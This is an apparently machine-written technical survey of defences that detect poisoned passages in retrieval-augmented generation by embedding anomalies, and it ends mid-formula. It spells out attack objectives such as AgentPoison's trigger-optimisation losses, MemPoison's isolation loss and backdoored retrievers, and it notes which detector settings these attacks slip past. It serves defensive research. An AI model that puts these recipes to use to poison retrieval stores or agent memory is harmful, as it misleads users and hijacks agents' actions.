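# Detecting trigger-based poisoned passages at retrieval time by anomalies in embedding space

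## Retrieval, triggers and the detector's place in the pipeline

When a question arrives, a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system fetches passages from a document store and puts them in a language model's prompt. The model can then draw on facts that are newer or more specialised than its training data. The store might hold Wikipedia, a company's internal files or a feed of news articles. Anyone who can write to those sources can also plant a passage in the store, which security researchers call poisoning. If a planted passage reaches the prompt, it can change the model's output or actions.

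Some poisoned passages appear in the results only when a query contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. One proposed defence examines passages' embeddings, the vectors that a neural network called an encoder assigns to texts so that related texts lie close together. A detector can compare a passage's embedding with those of a clean reference set, made up of passages the operator trusts, and compute an anomaly score that rises as the passage looks less like the clean ones. If the score crosses a threshold, the system drops the passage before it reaches the model. How much this helps depends on what the attacker controls and when the detector runs.

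### One query through a dense retriever

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) set out the design that many later systems follow. Its system has two trained encoders, one for questions and one for passages, each of which outputs a vector of 768 numbers. A passage's vector doesn't depend on the question, so the system can compute all the passage vectors in advance and store them in an index. The index in the paper held about 21 million 100-word passages from Wikipedia.

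Suppose a user asks who the bad guy is in *The Lord of the Rings*. The question encoder turns the question into a vector, and the index returns the k passages with the highest similarity to it, where similarity is the inner product of the two vectors:

sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Here q is the query, p is a passage, and E_Q and E_P are their encoders. A passage that describes Sauron as a villain can rank near the top for a question about the "bad guy" without containing those words, because training moved the embeddings of questions closer to those of the passages that answer them. The encoders and the index make up the retriever. The system then puts the k retrieved passages and the question in a prompt, and the language model writes its answer.

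Many systems instead rank by cosine similarity, which is the inner product after scaling both vectors to length one. Without that scaling, a passage can score higher because its vector is longer, which gives an attacker another way to raise its score. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found inner-product retrieval particularly vulnerable for this reason.

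Nothing in this procedure checks who wrote a passage or whether it is true. Write s_k(q) for the k-th highest similarity that any clean passage achieves with query q. A single planted passage p* enters the prompt when

sim(q, p*) > s_k(q)

A poisoned passage is among the k passages retrieved for a query if its similarity to the query exceeds the k-th highest similarity among the other passages (ignoring ties). *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls this the retrieval condition. Its generation condition is that the passage, once in the prompt, leads the model to the attacker's answer. A detector that works on embeddings tries to catch the passage either before or after it meets the retrieval condition.

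### What the attacker has to control

The problem took its present form in 2024, when several groups published attacks that differ mainly in which queries the inequality must hold for.

In PoisonedRAG, the attacker picks a question and a false answer in advance and writes passages for that pair. This target-question attack has no separate trigger phrase. The attacker must be able to add a few passages to the store, for instance by editing Wikipedia pages, but needs no access to the other passages or to the language model. In one version, the attacker doesn't need to know the retriever either. With five poisoned passages per question in a store of 2,681,468 clean ones, that version produced the attacker's answer for 97% of target questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

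A trigger attack is more demanding because the inequality has to hold for every query that contains the trigger, whatever else the query says, and fail for the rest. Phantom, an attack by Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), does this with a single planted document. Its objective raises the document's similarity to triggered queries and lowers its similarity to the same queries without the trigger. The triggers are ordinary words, such as the name of a brand or a celebrity, that people type of their own accord. With k set to 5, the document failed to appear for 0% to 10.7% of triggered queries, depending on which of six triggers was used. *BadRAG* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar contrast but covers a whole topic, with a group of related words as triggers and ten planted passages.

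AgentPoison (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) plants records in the memory or knowledge base of an agent, meaning a language model that takes actions. It optimises the trigger, rather than starting from a given word, so that triggered queries gather in a region of embedding space away from ordinary ones. An ordinary user is unlikely to type such a trigger by chance, so somebody has to get it into the query, a difficulty that Phantom and BadRAG avoid.

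All three attacks leave the retriever unmodified. The attacker needs to plant a handful of passages and, in the standard setting, have a copy of the encoder, which is realistic when the operator uses a public one. According to Zhang and colleagues, AgentPoison also requires knowing what the store contains. Phantom's basic version uses the language model's parameters too, although Chaudhari and colleagues got the attack to work on NVIDIA's Chat with RTX without knowing the product's retriever.

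These attacks are less dependable than their original papers suggest. When Zhang and colleagues re-ran them on Natural Questions, with the aim of making the model refuse to answer, AgentPoison succeeded on 99% of triggered queries, BadRAG on 35% and Phantom on none, because Phantom's document was not retrieved. When they then added more passages containing correct answers to the store, AgentPoison's success rate fell to 5%. The inequality suggests that this happened because more good passages near the query raise s_k(q), which the planted passage must exceed. A test of a detector should therefore begin by confirming that the retriever returns the attack's passages, since otherwise there is nothing to detect.

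Some attackers tamper with the encoders. In *TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024), the attacker trains a retriever to match triggered queries with planted texts, then publishes it with its store for people to download. The attacker needs the means to train a retriever and a victim willing to adopt it, but no access to the language model. On Natural Questions with Vicuna, the attacker's intended output appeared as an exact match 90% of the time, compared with 5% for a clean system. *Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024) requires less of the attacker, who poisons some of the data the victim uses to train the retriever, plants passages amounting to 0.048% of the store, and uses grammatical mistakes as triggers.

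Zhang and colleagues leave attacks that modify the retriever out of their benchmark, on the grounds that an attacker often can't modify one that is closed or comes from a trusted publisher. That seems right for many deployments, but a backdoored retriever poses a special problem for embedding-based detection, because the detector would normally measure distances between vectors that come from the attacker's own encoder. A second, independent encoder would avoid this, but the system would have to embed everything twice.

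### Why ordinary queries don't turn up the poison

Running many ordinary questions and reading the retrieved passages works poorly for finding passages planted in a trigger attack. Using Contriever, a widely used public retriever, Xue and colleagues found that a poisoned passage ranked first for 98.9% of triggered queries and 0.15% of ordinary ones, averaged over three question sets.

An auditor who ran 1,000 ordinary questions on that system and read the top ten passages for each would read 10,000 passages. Based on the BadRAG figures, three or four of the questions would retrieve a poisoned passage. The auditor may find it hard to recognise, because one version of the attack builds its passages from real but one-sided news articles.

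The figures depend a good deal on the retriever. The dense passage retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues almost never ranked a poisoned passage first for ordinary queries and did so for only 14% to 23% of triggered queries, so the attack on it was well hidden but fairly weak.

Monitoring answer quality doesn't help much either. In AgentPoison's tests, accuracy on queries without the trigger fell by an average of 0.74 percentage points, which an operator could easily mistake for noise. An auditor could test suspicious words instead, but the trigger could be any name, product or phrase the attacker chose.

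### At storage or at retrieval

A detector can therefore examine a passage at only two points, when the passage enters the store or after a query retrieves it.

The 2024 attack papers contain an early sketch of each. Cheng and colleagues propose searching a store for anomalous clusters of embeddings before connecting it to a language model. This storage-time check can use the passage, its vector and the rest of the store, and it can run for as long as needed. But it runs without a live query, so it can't determine which words will later retrieve the passage.

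Xue and colleagues propose masking words in the query and checking whether the retrieved passage's similarity to the query drops sharply, as it should when the masked word is the trigger. This check can only run at retrieval time, because it needs a query to mask. In their tests, the method separated triggered from ordinary queries well when the trigger was a single token (a word or part of a word). It did worse on longer triggers unless the defender masked the right number of tokens, which the defender doesn't know in practice.

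A retrieval-time detector can also compare each retrieved passage with the others. *GuardRAG* (2026) describes a defence that runs between retrieval and generation and judges the retrieved passages as a group. TrustRAG, one of five defences that *DenialRAG* (2026) tests against a poisoned store, clusters the passages and filters out those that look inconsistent. Such comparisons need clean passages in the group. Phantom plants one document, so with k = 5 that document is retrieved alongside four clean ones. AgentPoison aims to fill all k places, which leaves no clean passages when it succeeds.

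The main advantage of running a detector at retrieval rather than at storage is that its score can use the query or the neighbouring passages. A score that depends only on a passage's own vector and a fixed clean reference set is the same at both stages. Computing it later doesn't improve accuracy, though it does cover passages stored before the detector was installed.

A storage-time detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean passages would flag about 210,000 in a store of 21 million, and someone would have to review or discard them. A retrieval-time detector with the same error rate would remove at least one clean passage from the results of about 5% of queries when k is 5, assuming the errors are independent. It also has to run while the user waits.

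### Counting hits and false alarms

A made-up test shows how researchers score these detectors. Take 100 triggered queries, each run against a store with its own single planted passage, and let the retriever return five passages every time. That gives 500 retrieved passages. Suppose the planted passage is among the five for 80 of the queries, and a retrieval-time detector then does the following:

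| Retrieved passages | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Clean | 21 | 399 | 420 |

The retrieval success rate is the share of attacked queries for which a poisoned passage enters the top k, here 80%. The detection rate, or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of poisoned passages that the detector flags, here 72 of 80, or 90%. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate (FPR), is the share of clean passages that it flags, here 21 of 420, or 5%.

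The attack success rate is the share of attacked queries for which the model produces the attacker's intended output. If this happens for 60 of 100 attacked queries without a detector, and for 6 once the system removes the passages the detector flags, the rate drops from 60% to 6%.

The 90% and 5% rates both come from the same threshold. A lower threshold would flag more poisoned passages, but also more clean ones. The operating point is the threshold in use together with the two rates it produces.

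Papers often also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the fraction of pairs, each with one poisoned and one clean passage, in which the poisoned passage has the higher score. The 80 poisoned and 420 clean passages form 33,600 pairs, so if the poisoned passage scores higher in 32,256 of them, AUROC is 0.96. Guessing would give 0.5. A high AUROC means that the ranking is good overall, but an operator can't work out from it the detection rate at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

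The table also includes only attack queries, unlike real traffic. If one query in 1,000 contained the trigger, 1,000 queries would return 5,000 passages, of which on average fewer than one would be poisoned. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 250 clean passages. Almost everything it flagged would therefore be clean, even though the detector was no worse.

Published success rates are also hard to compare directly because papers define success differently. In *BadRAG*, Xue and colleagues count a retrieval as successful when at least one poisoned passage appears in the top k. Chen and colleagues require every retrieved record to be poisoned, so their average of 81.2% meets a stricter standard than the same figure would in *BadRAG*. They measure how often the agent chooses the attacker's action among cases where retrieval succeeded, but their end-to-end rate, which averages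 62.6%, covers all test cases. Test queries can also differ. In *MEMSAD*, a paper on detecting poisoned agent memory, Gowda (2026) had to correct an evaluation protocol that didn't match the triggered queries Chen and colleagues had specified.

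## Where poisoned passages lie in the embedding space

A detector that scores passages by position can work only if poisoned passages lie where clean ones rarely do. Some attacks deliberately place them in empty regions, where they have little competition. Others place the passage as close as possible to one question, where relevant clean passages may also lie.

### Triggers that lead to an empty region

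AgentPoison is the clearest case of an attack that moves its poisoned records away from everything else in the embedding space. The agents that Chen and colleagues attacked keep records of past tasks. Each record has an earlier query as its key and a description of what the agent did as its value. The retriever embeds only the keys, with the same encoder it uses for new queries. A poisoned record's key is an ordinary query with the trigger inserted, so the trigger shifts the key much as it shifts a user's query. The malicious content is in the value, so it doesn't affect the vector.

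The attacker looks for a trigger t that minimises

L(t) = L_uni(t) + λ L_cpt(t)

where λ sets the balance between the two terms. The uniqueness loss is

L_uni(t) = −average of ‖E(q ⊕ t) − c_n‖

Here E is the encoder, q ⊕ t is an ordinary query q with the trigger inserted, and c_1 to c_N are the centres of the clusters that the clean keys form. The average runs over a sample of queries and all N centres. Because of the minus sign, a lower loss means a larger distance, so this term pushes triggered queries away from the clean keys. The compactness loss is

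L_cpt(t) = average of ‖E(q ⊕ t) − m_t‖

where m_t is the mean embedding of the triggered queries. This term pulls triggered queries towards each other, whatever the rest of each query is about. Two further constraints keep the trigger readable and make the model likely to take the attacker's action.

The attacker wants both terms because of the retrieval condition, sim(q, p*) > s_k(q). Compactness raises the left side, because a triggered query lands near the poisoned keys. Uniqueness lowers the right side, because the clean keys are far from the triggered query and even the best of them matches it poorly. Uniqueness also keeps the poison away from ordinary queries, which hides it.

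Apart from its sign, the uniqueness loss is an average distance from clean data, which is a crude anomaly score. An attacker who minimises the loss therefore maximises something close to what a distance-based detector measures. The attacker can relax this term to be less conspicuous, but clean records are then more likely to be retrieved in place of the poisoned ones.

A large average distance from the clean cluster centres doesn't guarantee a large distance from the nearest one. For example, if two centres lie on a line at 0 and 10, points at 5 and 10 both have an average distance of 5 from the centres, but the distance to the nearest centre is 5 for the first point and 0 for the second.

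Chen and colleagues plot the embeddings at several stages of the search, for several encoders. As the search proceeds, the triggered queries gather into a compact cluster apart from the ordinary ones. The team finds that a trigger optimised on one encoder often works on others, and suggests that the region these queries occupy is unusual for any encoder trained on similar data. If that's right, the poisoned passages might also be unusual in the embedding space of a detector that uses its own separate encoder.

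### The same pattern in two later attacks

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, attack agents whose memory system selects and rewrites what users say before storing it. The attacker can't write to the memory directly and has to plant the poison through conversation. The trigger must survive the rewriting, so one part of the objective makes it resemble a proper name. The other two parts are close relatives of AgentPoison's. A concentration loss pulls texts that contain the trigger towards their common centre, and an isolation loss keeps them away from benign texts:

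L_iso = average of max(0, δ − ‖E(x) − c_n‖)

where x is a text containing the trigger, the c_n are again cluster centres of benign texts, and δ is a safety margin. The penalty applies only when a text comes within δ of a centre. In the example with centres at 0 and 10, a margin of 4 would penalise the point at 10 and leave the point at 5 alone. So this loss deals with the nearest clean cluster, which AgentPoison's average can miss, but it stops pushing once the texts are far enough away.

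Both papers include ablations that rerun the attack with one term removed. The table gives retrieval success, which for AgentPoison means that every retrieved record is poisoned and for MemPoison means that the top-ranked memory is the poisoned one. The values can therefore be compared within a row but not between the two attacks.

| Attack and agent | Full objective | Without separation from clean texts | Without compactness |
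|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, driving | 80.0% | 57.4% | 63.0% |
| AgentPoison, question answering | 65.5% | 25.5% | 38.6% |
| AgentPoison, health records | 98.9% | 65.6% | 82.0% |
| MemPoison, personal assistant | 98% | 78% | 56% |
| MemPoison, medical | 94% | 63% | 30% |
| MemPoison, financial | 95% | 33% | 24% |

Both terms matter in every row, but separation matters more for AgentPoison and compactness matters more for MemPoison, possibly because the MemPoison attacker plants a single entry that has to be near every triggered query, while the AgentPoison attacker plants 2 to 20 records.

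Separation also protects the agent's ordinary work. Without the uniqueness term, AgentPoison's accuracy on untriggered queries fell from 65.7% to 57.1% for question answering, compared with 62.8% without compactness, and the other two agents show the same order. (Chen and colleagues' text has it the other way round, with accuracy depending more on compactness, but their own numbers don't bear that out.)

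MemPoison also reports cosine similarities between pairs of texts in the full embedding space. Wang and colleagues took 2,000 benign records, added the trigger to a copy of each, and embedded both sets with MiniLM, a small public encoder. Pairs of triggered texts were very similar, with a sharp peak in the distribution. Similarities between benign texts varied much more, and pairs with one text from each set had lower similarities than either. This is good evidence that the cluster is real, although the triggered texts were benign records with a trigger added, not the malicious entry an attacker would plant.

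MiniLM may also be a favourable choice because it seems less prone to anisotropy, in which an encoder's vectors crowd into a narrow cone and even unrelated texts get similar vectors. When Wang and colleagues compared 5,000 random pairs of texts, the encoders ANCE, E5 and Arctic gave unexpectedly high similarities, while MiniLM gave lower ones. The more crowded encoders also tended to be more vulnerable to triggers optimised on other encoders. A cosine similarity of, say, 0.7 might be unusual in one encoder but ordinary in another, so a detector needs a separate threshold for each.

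The same pattern appears with images. *MemVenom* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) attacks web agents that use a screenshot of the current page as the query. The trigger is a visual mark at a fixed place in the screenshot. The objective pulls the embeddings of triggered screenshots together and pushes them away from those of untriggered screenshots and benign items in memory. The attacker then plants the triggered screenshot whose embedding is closest to the centre of the cluster, so the poison lies in the unusual region by construction.

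In the MemVenom plots, the triggered screenshots start close to the benign ones and drift away as the optimisation proceeds, but no measured distances accompany the plots. In an ablation on one agent, removing the whole retrieval component cut the recall of malicious memories from 96% to zero. Because the whole component was removed, this result can't separate the effect of distance from that of compactness.

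### Adding text to a known question

An attacker who knows the target question doesn't need to put the poisoned passage in an empty region of the embedding space. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple attack on medical retrieval, where the planted passage is the question followed by any text the attacker chooses. The attack works even when the added text is unrelated to the question, which is a little surprising.

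Their explanation is a property they call orthogonal augmentation. Let f be the encoder, q the question and p the added text. If the embeddings of q and p are close to perpendicular, they argue, then

f(q ⊕ p) ≈ f(q) + v, with f(q) · v ≈ 0

The added text moves the embedding, but by a vector v at roughly a right angle to the question's own. The inner product of the question and the planted passage is then

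f(q) · f(q ⊕ p) ≈ f(q) · f(q) + f(q) · v ≈ f(q) · f(q)

which is about what the question would score against an exact copy of itself.

Xian and colleagues tested this by adding three sets of texts to questions from a medical exam. The average angle between the shift and the question ranged from 92.5 to 99.1 degrees under Contriever, and from 95.9 to 98.9 degrees under MedCPT, an encoder trained on biomedical searches. The table of these angles is inconsistent, because it lists positive inner products between the shift and the question, while an angle above 90 degrees implies a negative one. The main claim holds whichever sign is right, since the inner products are at most about 4% of the question's inner product with itself.

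The stated condition, that the added text and the question have perpendicular embeddings, looks less well supported. Under MedCPT, even the least similar set of added texts had an average inner product of 62.5 with the questions, compared with 88.8 for a question with itself and zero for perpendicular vectors. The shift was still close to a right angle, so the effect seems to extend beyond the cases the explanation covers.

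Geometry may explain part of the effect. If two vectors have the same length, the shift from the first to the second makes an angle with the first of 90 degrees plus half the angle between them. A shift at 97 degrees therefore means that the combined text lies about 14 degrees from the question. In a system that ranks by cosine similarity, finding that the shift is nearly perpendicular would be the same as finding that the passage stayed near the question. MedCPT's vectors are only roughly equal in length, but if they are treated as equal, the measured angles put the planted passages about 12 to 18 degrees from the question.

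Poisoned passages also rank highly because even the nearest clean passages are not very similar to the question. Xian and colleagues measured the angle between each question and its five nearest clean passages in a collection of medical textbooks. Under Contriever, the angle averaged 69 to 72 degrees, depending on the question set. The clean passages' inner product with the question was only 15% to 28% of the question's inner product with itself, so a planted passage that keeps most of that similarity easily outranks them. Under MedCPT, the angles were 41 to 53 degrees and the share was 45% to 69%, so a planted passage has a much smaller advantage. The 70-degree figure is therefore specific to Contriever on these questions, and a detector that relied on it would need recalibrating for another encoder.

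A question with a paragraph appended to it doesn't always stay close to the original question in the embedding space. With Contriever, the planted passage reached the top two for at least 99% of questions from the exam set with the longest questions, which average 177 tokens. For the set with the shortest, which average 17 tokens, the rate was 58% to 64%. Presumably a short question has less influence on the embedding once a paragraph follows it. Rewording the question can also lower the rate. When GPT-4 paraphrased the questions, the planted passages still reached the top two at least 90% of the time in 25 of 45 settings, but in one setting the rate fell from 84% to 54%.

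Xian and colleagues also argue that planted passages should be far from clean ones, and they use this idea to build a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance. The angles give some support for this: if a planted passage is 15 degrees from the question and a clean one is 48 degrees from it, the two must be at least 33 degrees apart. But whether 33 degrees is unusual depends on how far apart clean passages are, which has to be measured separately.

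### The case that poison and clean passages overlap

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, are more pessimistic about detecting poisoned passages by their position. They point out that the retriever selects passages close to the query, which include both successful poisoned passages and relevant clean ones, so a detector that uses only vectors may confuse the two. Their method, GMTP, instead hides the words that contribute most to the similarity and tests whether a language model can predict them.

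They illustrate the argument with a plot of 100 queries and the five most relevant clean and poisoned passages for each. The plot doesn't show distances or which attack was used. The encoder is a version of Contriever fine-tuned on search queries. Such training moves queries and relevant passages closer together, so the 70-degree gap that Xian and colleagues found may be smaller here.

The argument is right that closeness to the query can't be suspicious in itself. But it doesn't rule out that poison is *closer* than relevant passages usually are, or differs from them in some other direction. Kim and colleagues' own experiments contain a counterexample. Under Contriever, a baseline filter that uses only the length of each passage's vector removed between 95% and 100% of the retrieved poison, for one target-question attack and two trigger attacks on three question sets. Under the dense passage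 retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues, the same filter removed at most 13%, and usually almost none.

The vectors separated the poison in only one encoder. Xian and colleagues also found a difference between encoders. Vector length caught over 95% of their poison under Contriever, but less than half with two other encoders. They suggest that Contriever gives longer texts longer vectors, in which case the filter was partly measuring word count. The filter also removed good passages. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, this lowered a standard measure of ranking quality (nDCG, where 1 is perfect) from 0.60 to 0.38 when there was no attack.

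Kim and colleagues' results for trigger attacks suggest that poisoned passages are most likely to overlap with clean ones when the trigger is a popular word. They used an everyday product name as the trigger and planted five passages, which could fill up to 1,000 retrieval places across 200 triggered queries. Phantom's passages filled 910 to 964 of those places under Contriever, but only 145 to 447 under the dense passage retriever. One reason they offer is that clean passages mentioning the product are strong competitors. AgentPoison avoids this problem by choosing a trigger that clean records don't match, whereas a Phantom attacker who starts from a popular word has to place passages in a region that already holds many clean ones.

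### What a two-dimensional plot can't show

Much of the evidence on where poisoned passages lie consists of two-dimensional plots of spaces with hundreds of dimensions. The plots in *MemPoison* and the GMTP paper use principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the two directions in which the data vary most. This can shrink the distance between two points but never increase it. For example, two unit vectors at right angles are 1.41 apart but can appear at the same point in the plot.

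A gap in a PCA plot is therefore real, while an overlap may be an artefact. That weakens the GMTP plot as evidence, especially since vector length alone separated nearly all the poison under the same encoder. (Nonlinear methods such as t-SNE can distort distances in both directions, so with those even a gap proves little.)

A clean gap in a plot can also mislead. Wang and colleagues plotted as many triggered texts as benign ones. When half the points share a trigger, the trigger is likely to be one of the main sources of variation, and PCA will pick out the direction that shows it. With one poisoned entry among 2,000 clean ones, PCA might well pick two other directions and show no gap. A plot of a few thousand points also reveals little about rare clean passages, such as tables or foreign-language fragments, that lie in unusual places. In a store of millions, those passages could cause most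 of the false alarms.

### Too far from clean passages, or too close to the query

These findings suggest that a detector might recognize a poisoned passage because it lies too far from clean passages or too close to the query that retrieved it.

Attacks with an optimised trigger, such as AgentPoison, MemPoison and MemVenom, should produce the distance signal as soon as the poison enters the store, because they optimise for distance. The poison should also be unusually close to any triggered query, since compactness puts both in the same cluster.

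Target-question attacks should mainly produce the closeness signal, especially when the planted passage contains the question itself. The signal should be strong under Contriever, where clean passages are far from the query, and weaker under MedCPT. Harmless passages can also trigger it, such as a page of frequently asked questions that repeats a user's question almost word for word. Target-question attacks may also produce some distance signal if a passage that opens with a question looks odd among textbook paragraphs.

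Poisoned passages are hardest to locate in the embedding space when their triggers are everyday words. Phantom's objective separates triggered queries from untriggered ones, but it does not push the poisoned passage away from clean passages about the same product or celebrity, so distance from those passages could be a faint signal. Closeness to triggered queries looks more promising, because the poisoned passage must outrank the clean ones to be retrieved, though only by a small margin.

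## What distance and density-ratio scores compute

An anomaly score turns a passage's embedding into a single number, and the formula determines which passages look strange. Suppose clean embeddings have only two dimensions and form a Gaussian cloud (a bell curve in each direction) centred at (0, 0). The variance is 4 horizontally and 0.25 vertically, so the cloud is four times as wide as it is tall. Passage A at (2, 0) is ordinary, passage B at (0, 2) is poisoned, and passage C at (0, −2) is clean but rare.

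All three points lie at distance 2 from the centre, so plain distance can't separate them. Relative to the cloud's spread, A is one standard deviation from the centre, while B and C are four. Separating B from C requires some information about where poison tends to lie.

### Length, centre and neighbours

The simplest score is the vector norm, or length:

s(x) = ‖x‖

Here x is the passage's embedding. This score relies on the attack making vectors unusually long, which helps an attacker when the retriever ranks by inner product. Many encoders scale every vector to length one, which makes the score the same for all passages. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026), which re-tests ten defences, lists the norm test as inert for this reason. Where lengths vary, the score may mostly reflect word count, as it seems to with Contriever.

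Another option is the distance from the centre of the store. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, uses

s(x) = 1 − cos(x, c̄)

where c̄ is the mean embedding of the corpus. This works on unit-length vectors, but it assumes that the clean passages form one compact cloud. If a store covers both medicine and tax law, its mean may fall in the gap between the two subjects, and a poisoned passage in that gap would look more normal than any real one.

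Nearest-neighbour scores avoid that assumption. They use

s(x) = ‖x − c₍ₘ₎(x)‖

where c₍ₘ₎(x) is the m-th closest passage in the clean reference set. (Most papers call this number k, but here k is the number of retrieved passages.) The clean data can have any shape, as long as every kind of clean passage has at least m close relatives in the reference set. If the set contained a passage at (0, −1.8), then with m = 1 the score of C would be at most 0.2, and the detector could clear it without knowing anything about the attack. Without such a relative, C looks as strange as B.

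The choice of m matters most when the reference set isn't clean. Suppose an operator uses the whole store as the reference, with m = 5, and an AgentPoison attacker has planted 20 records. Those records form a tight cluster by design, so each one's five nearest neighbours are other planted records, and it gets a low score. A larger m would help, but it would also raise the scores of clean passages on topics with few passages.

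*In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data* (2026) found that the mean AUROC of a nearest-neighbour score on tables of numbers fell from 87.1% to 70.0% when the reference data included a small share of unlabelled anomalies. The mean AUROC of a mixture of fitted Gaussians fell further, from 87.9% to 65.9%, presumably because the anomalies shifted the fit towards themselves. This mechanism doesn't depend on the kind of data, though text embeddings may behave differently.

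### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures each direction in units of the clean data's own spread. Its square is

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the mean of the clean embeddings and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records the variance in each direction. The formula is easier to read along the cloud's principal axes, the eigenvectors of Σ:

D²(x) = Σⱼ lⱼ² / λⱼ

Here lⱼ is how far x lies from the mean along axis j, and λⱼ is the clean variance along that axis. This gives 2²/4 = 1 for A and 2²/0.25 = 16 for both B and C, so a step of the same size counts 16 times as much in the narrow direction as in the wide one.

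The score assumes that one Gaussian describes the clean data reasonably well. A store with several subjects violates this assumption, but an operator can fit a separate mean for each subject and use the smallest resulting distance.

Distance scores can also fail, less obviously, because they add up many directions that carry no information. If clean embeddings are Gaussian in 768 dimensions, their squared Mahalanobis distances average 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. A poisoned passage that lies five standard deviations out along one axis and is ordinary along the rest would be a clear outlier on that axis alone. But that axis adds only about 25 to the total, less than one standard deviation of the clean scores.

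Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found this pattern in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* when they used an image-recognition network's internal vectors to separate two similar collections of pictures. The 120 axes with the largest variance distinguished the collections, but the remaining axes contributed about equally to the scores of both, and the AUROC was only 75%. In a simulation where a single axis carried all the difference, the AUROC was 83%.

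### When the covariance can't be inverted

The detector has to estimate Σ from the reference set. With n clean passages x₁ to xₙ, the usual estimate is

S = (1 / (n − 1)) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ

Subtracting the mean leaves n vectors that sum to zero, so they span at most n − 1 directions. The estimated variance is zero in every direction orthogonal to these. With 500 passages in 768 dimensions, at least 269 directions have zero variance, so S has no inverse and computing D² would require dividing by zero in each of them.

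With 769 passages, the estimated covariance matrix can be inverted, but the inverse is unreliable because the smallest estimated variances tend to be much too small. Inverting them gives the most weight to the worst-measured directions.

The usual repair is shrinkage, which blends S with a round cloud of the same average variance. Xian and colleagues use

Σ_β = (1 − β) S + β (Tr(S) / d) I

where d is the number of dimensions, Tr(S) is the sum of the variances, I is the identity matrix and β lies between 0 and 1. Each variance λⱼ becomes (1 − β)λⱼ + βλ̄, where λ̄ is the average. Since λ̄ is positive, no variance can be zero any more, and the matrix has an inverse.

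In the example, λ̄ is 2.125. With β = 0.1, the vertical variance rises from 0.25 to 0.4375, so the squared distance of B falls from 16 to about 9.1. The horizontal variance drops slightly, so the squared distance of A rises from 1 to about 1.05. At β = 1, all three points would score about 1.9, and the detector would reduce to plain distance.

Too much shrinkage therefore removes the information that made the score useful. Xian and colleagues, who screen passages before they enter the store, tried six values of β. For their attack, which appends text to a known question, the detection rate was 99% with β between 0.001 and 0.01, and 95% to 98% with β = 0.2. The decline appears in all six rows of their results, although the standard errors (up to 8 points) are larger than the decline. They recommend choosing β by cross-validation.

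Shrinkage makes the covariance matrix invertible, but it adds no information about directions the reference set never covered. It assigns them all the same small variance, βλ̄. A new clean passage will usually differ from the old ones in some of those directions, and when β is small, those differences greatly increase its anomaly score.

### The best test for a known attack

Distance scores describe only the clean data. If we also knew the distribution of the poisoned passages, we could detect them from their embeddings with the provably best test, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out in 1933.

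Let p₀(x) be the probability density of clean embeddings and p₁(x) that of poisoned ones. A detector flags every embedding in some region R. Its false-alarm rate is the share of p₀ that lies in R, and its detection rate is the share of p₁ in R. The operator will tolerate a false-alarm rate of at most α and wants the highest detection rate available. The answer is to flag the region

R* = {x : r(x) > t}, with r(x) = p₁(x) / p₀(x)

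where t is the threshold that makes the false-alarm rate exactly α.

To see why, compare R* with any other region R whose false-alarm rate is at most α. At every point inside R* the quantity p₁ − t p₀ is positive, and at every point outside it is zero or negative. R* therefore collects at least as much of this quantity as R does. Rearranging gives

TPR(R*) − TPR(R) ≥ t [FPR(R*) − FPR(R)] ≥ 0

so no other region detects more. It's a bit like shopping on a budget. Each patch of the embedding space costs some false alarms and buys some detections, and the best plan is to buy the patches with the most detections per false alarm until the budget runs out.

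The last column below gives the natural logarithm of the density ratio r, assuming the poison is Gaussian and centred at B, with variance 0.25 in each direction.

| Point | Distance from centre | D² | D² with β = 0.1 | Log density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 2 | 1 | 1.05 | −14.1 |
| B, poisoned | 2 | 16 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| C, rare but clean | 2 | 16 | 9.1 | −22.6 |

An embedding at B is about 12,000 times as probable under the poison distribution as under the clean one, while C gets the lowest score of the three. The ratio identifies the rare clean passage as clean, which Mahalanobis distance can't do.

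This depends on the assumption about the attack. If an attacker's trigger led to C instead, the poison there would also score −22.6 and rank as the least suspicious of the three, but a distance score would still flag it. Distance is the best test when the poison's location is unknown. If p₁ is constant across a large region, r is high exactly where p₀ is low, which for Gaussian clean data is where D² is large.

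### Ways to estimate the ratio

In practice both densities are unknown, and the operator has to estimate the ratio from samples.

One approach is to fit a Gaussian to each group. The log ratio is then

log r(x) = ½ [D₀²(x) − D₁²(x)] + ½ log(|Σ₀| / |Σ₁|)

where D₀ and D₁ are the Mahalanobis distances to the clean and poisoned groups and |Σ| is a determinant, which measures a cloud's volume. For B this is ½(16 − 0) + 1.4 = 9.4. The method needs examples of poison, and each covariance matrix in 768 dimensions has 295,296 separate entries to estimate.

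Dropping the Gaussian assumption makes the estimates even less stable. A nearest-neighbour estimate of density is proportional to 1/ρᵈ, where ρ is the distance to the m-th neighbour. In d = 768 dimensions, a 1% error in ρ changes the estimate by a factor of about 2,000.

**Relative Mahalanobis distance.** This method replaces the poison with a background distribution. Ren and colleagues proposed it in their 2021 paper as a repair for the uninformative directions described above:

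RMD(x) = D²_c(x) − D²_bg(x)

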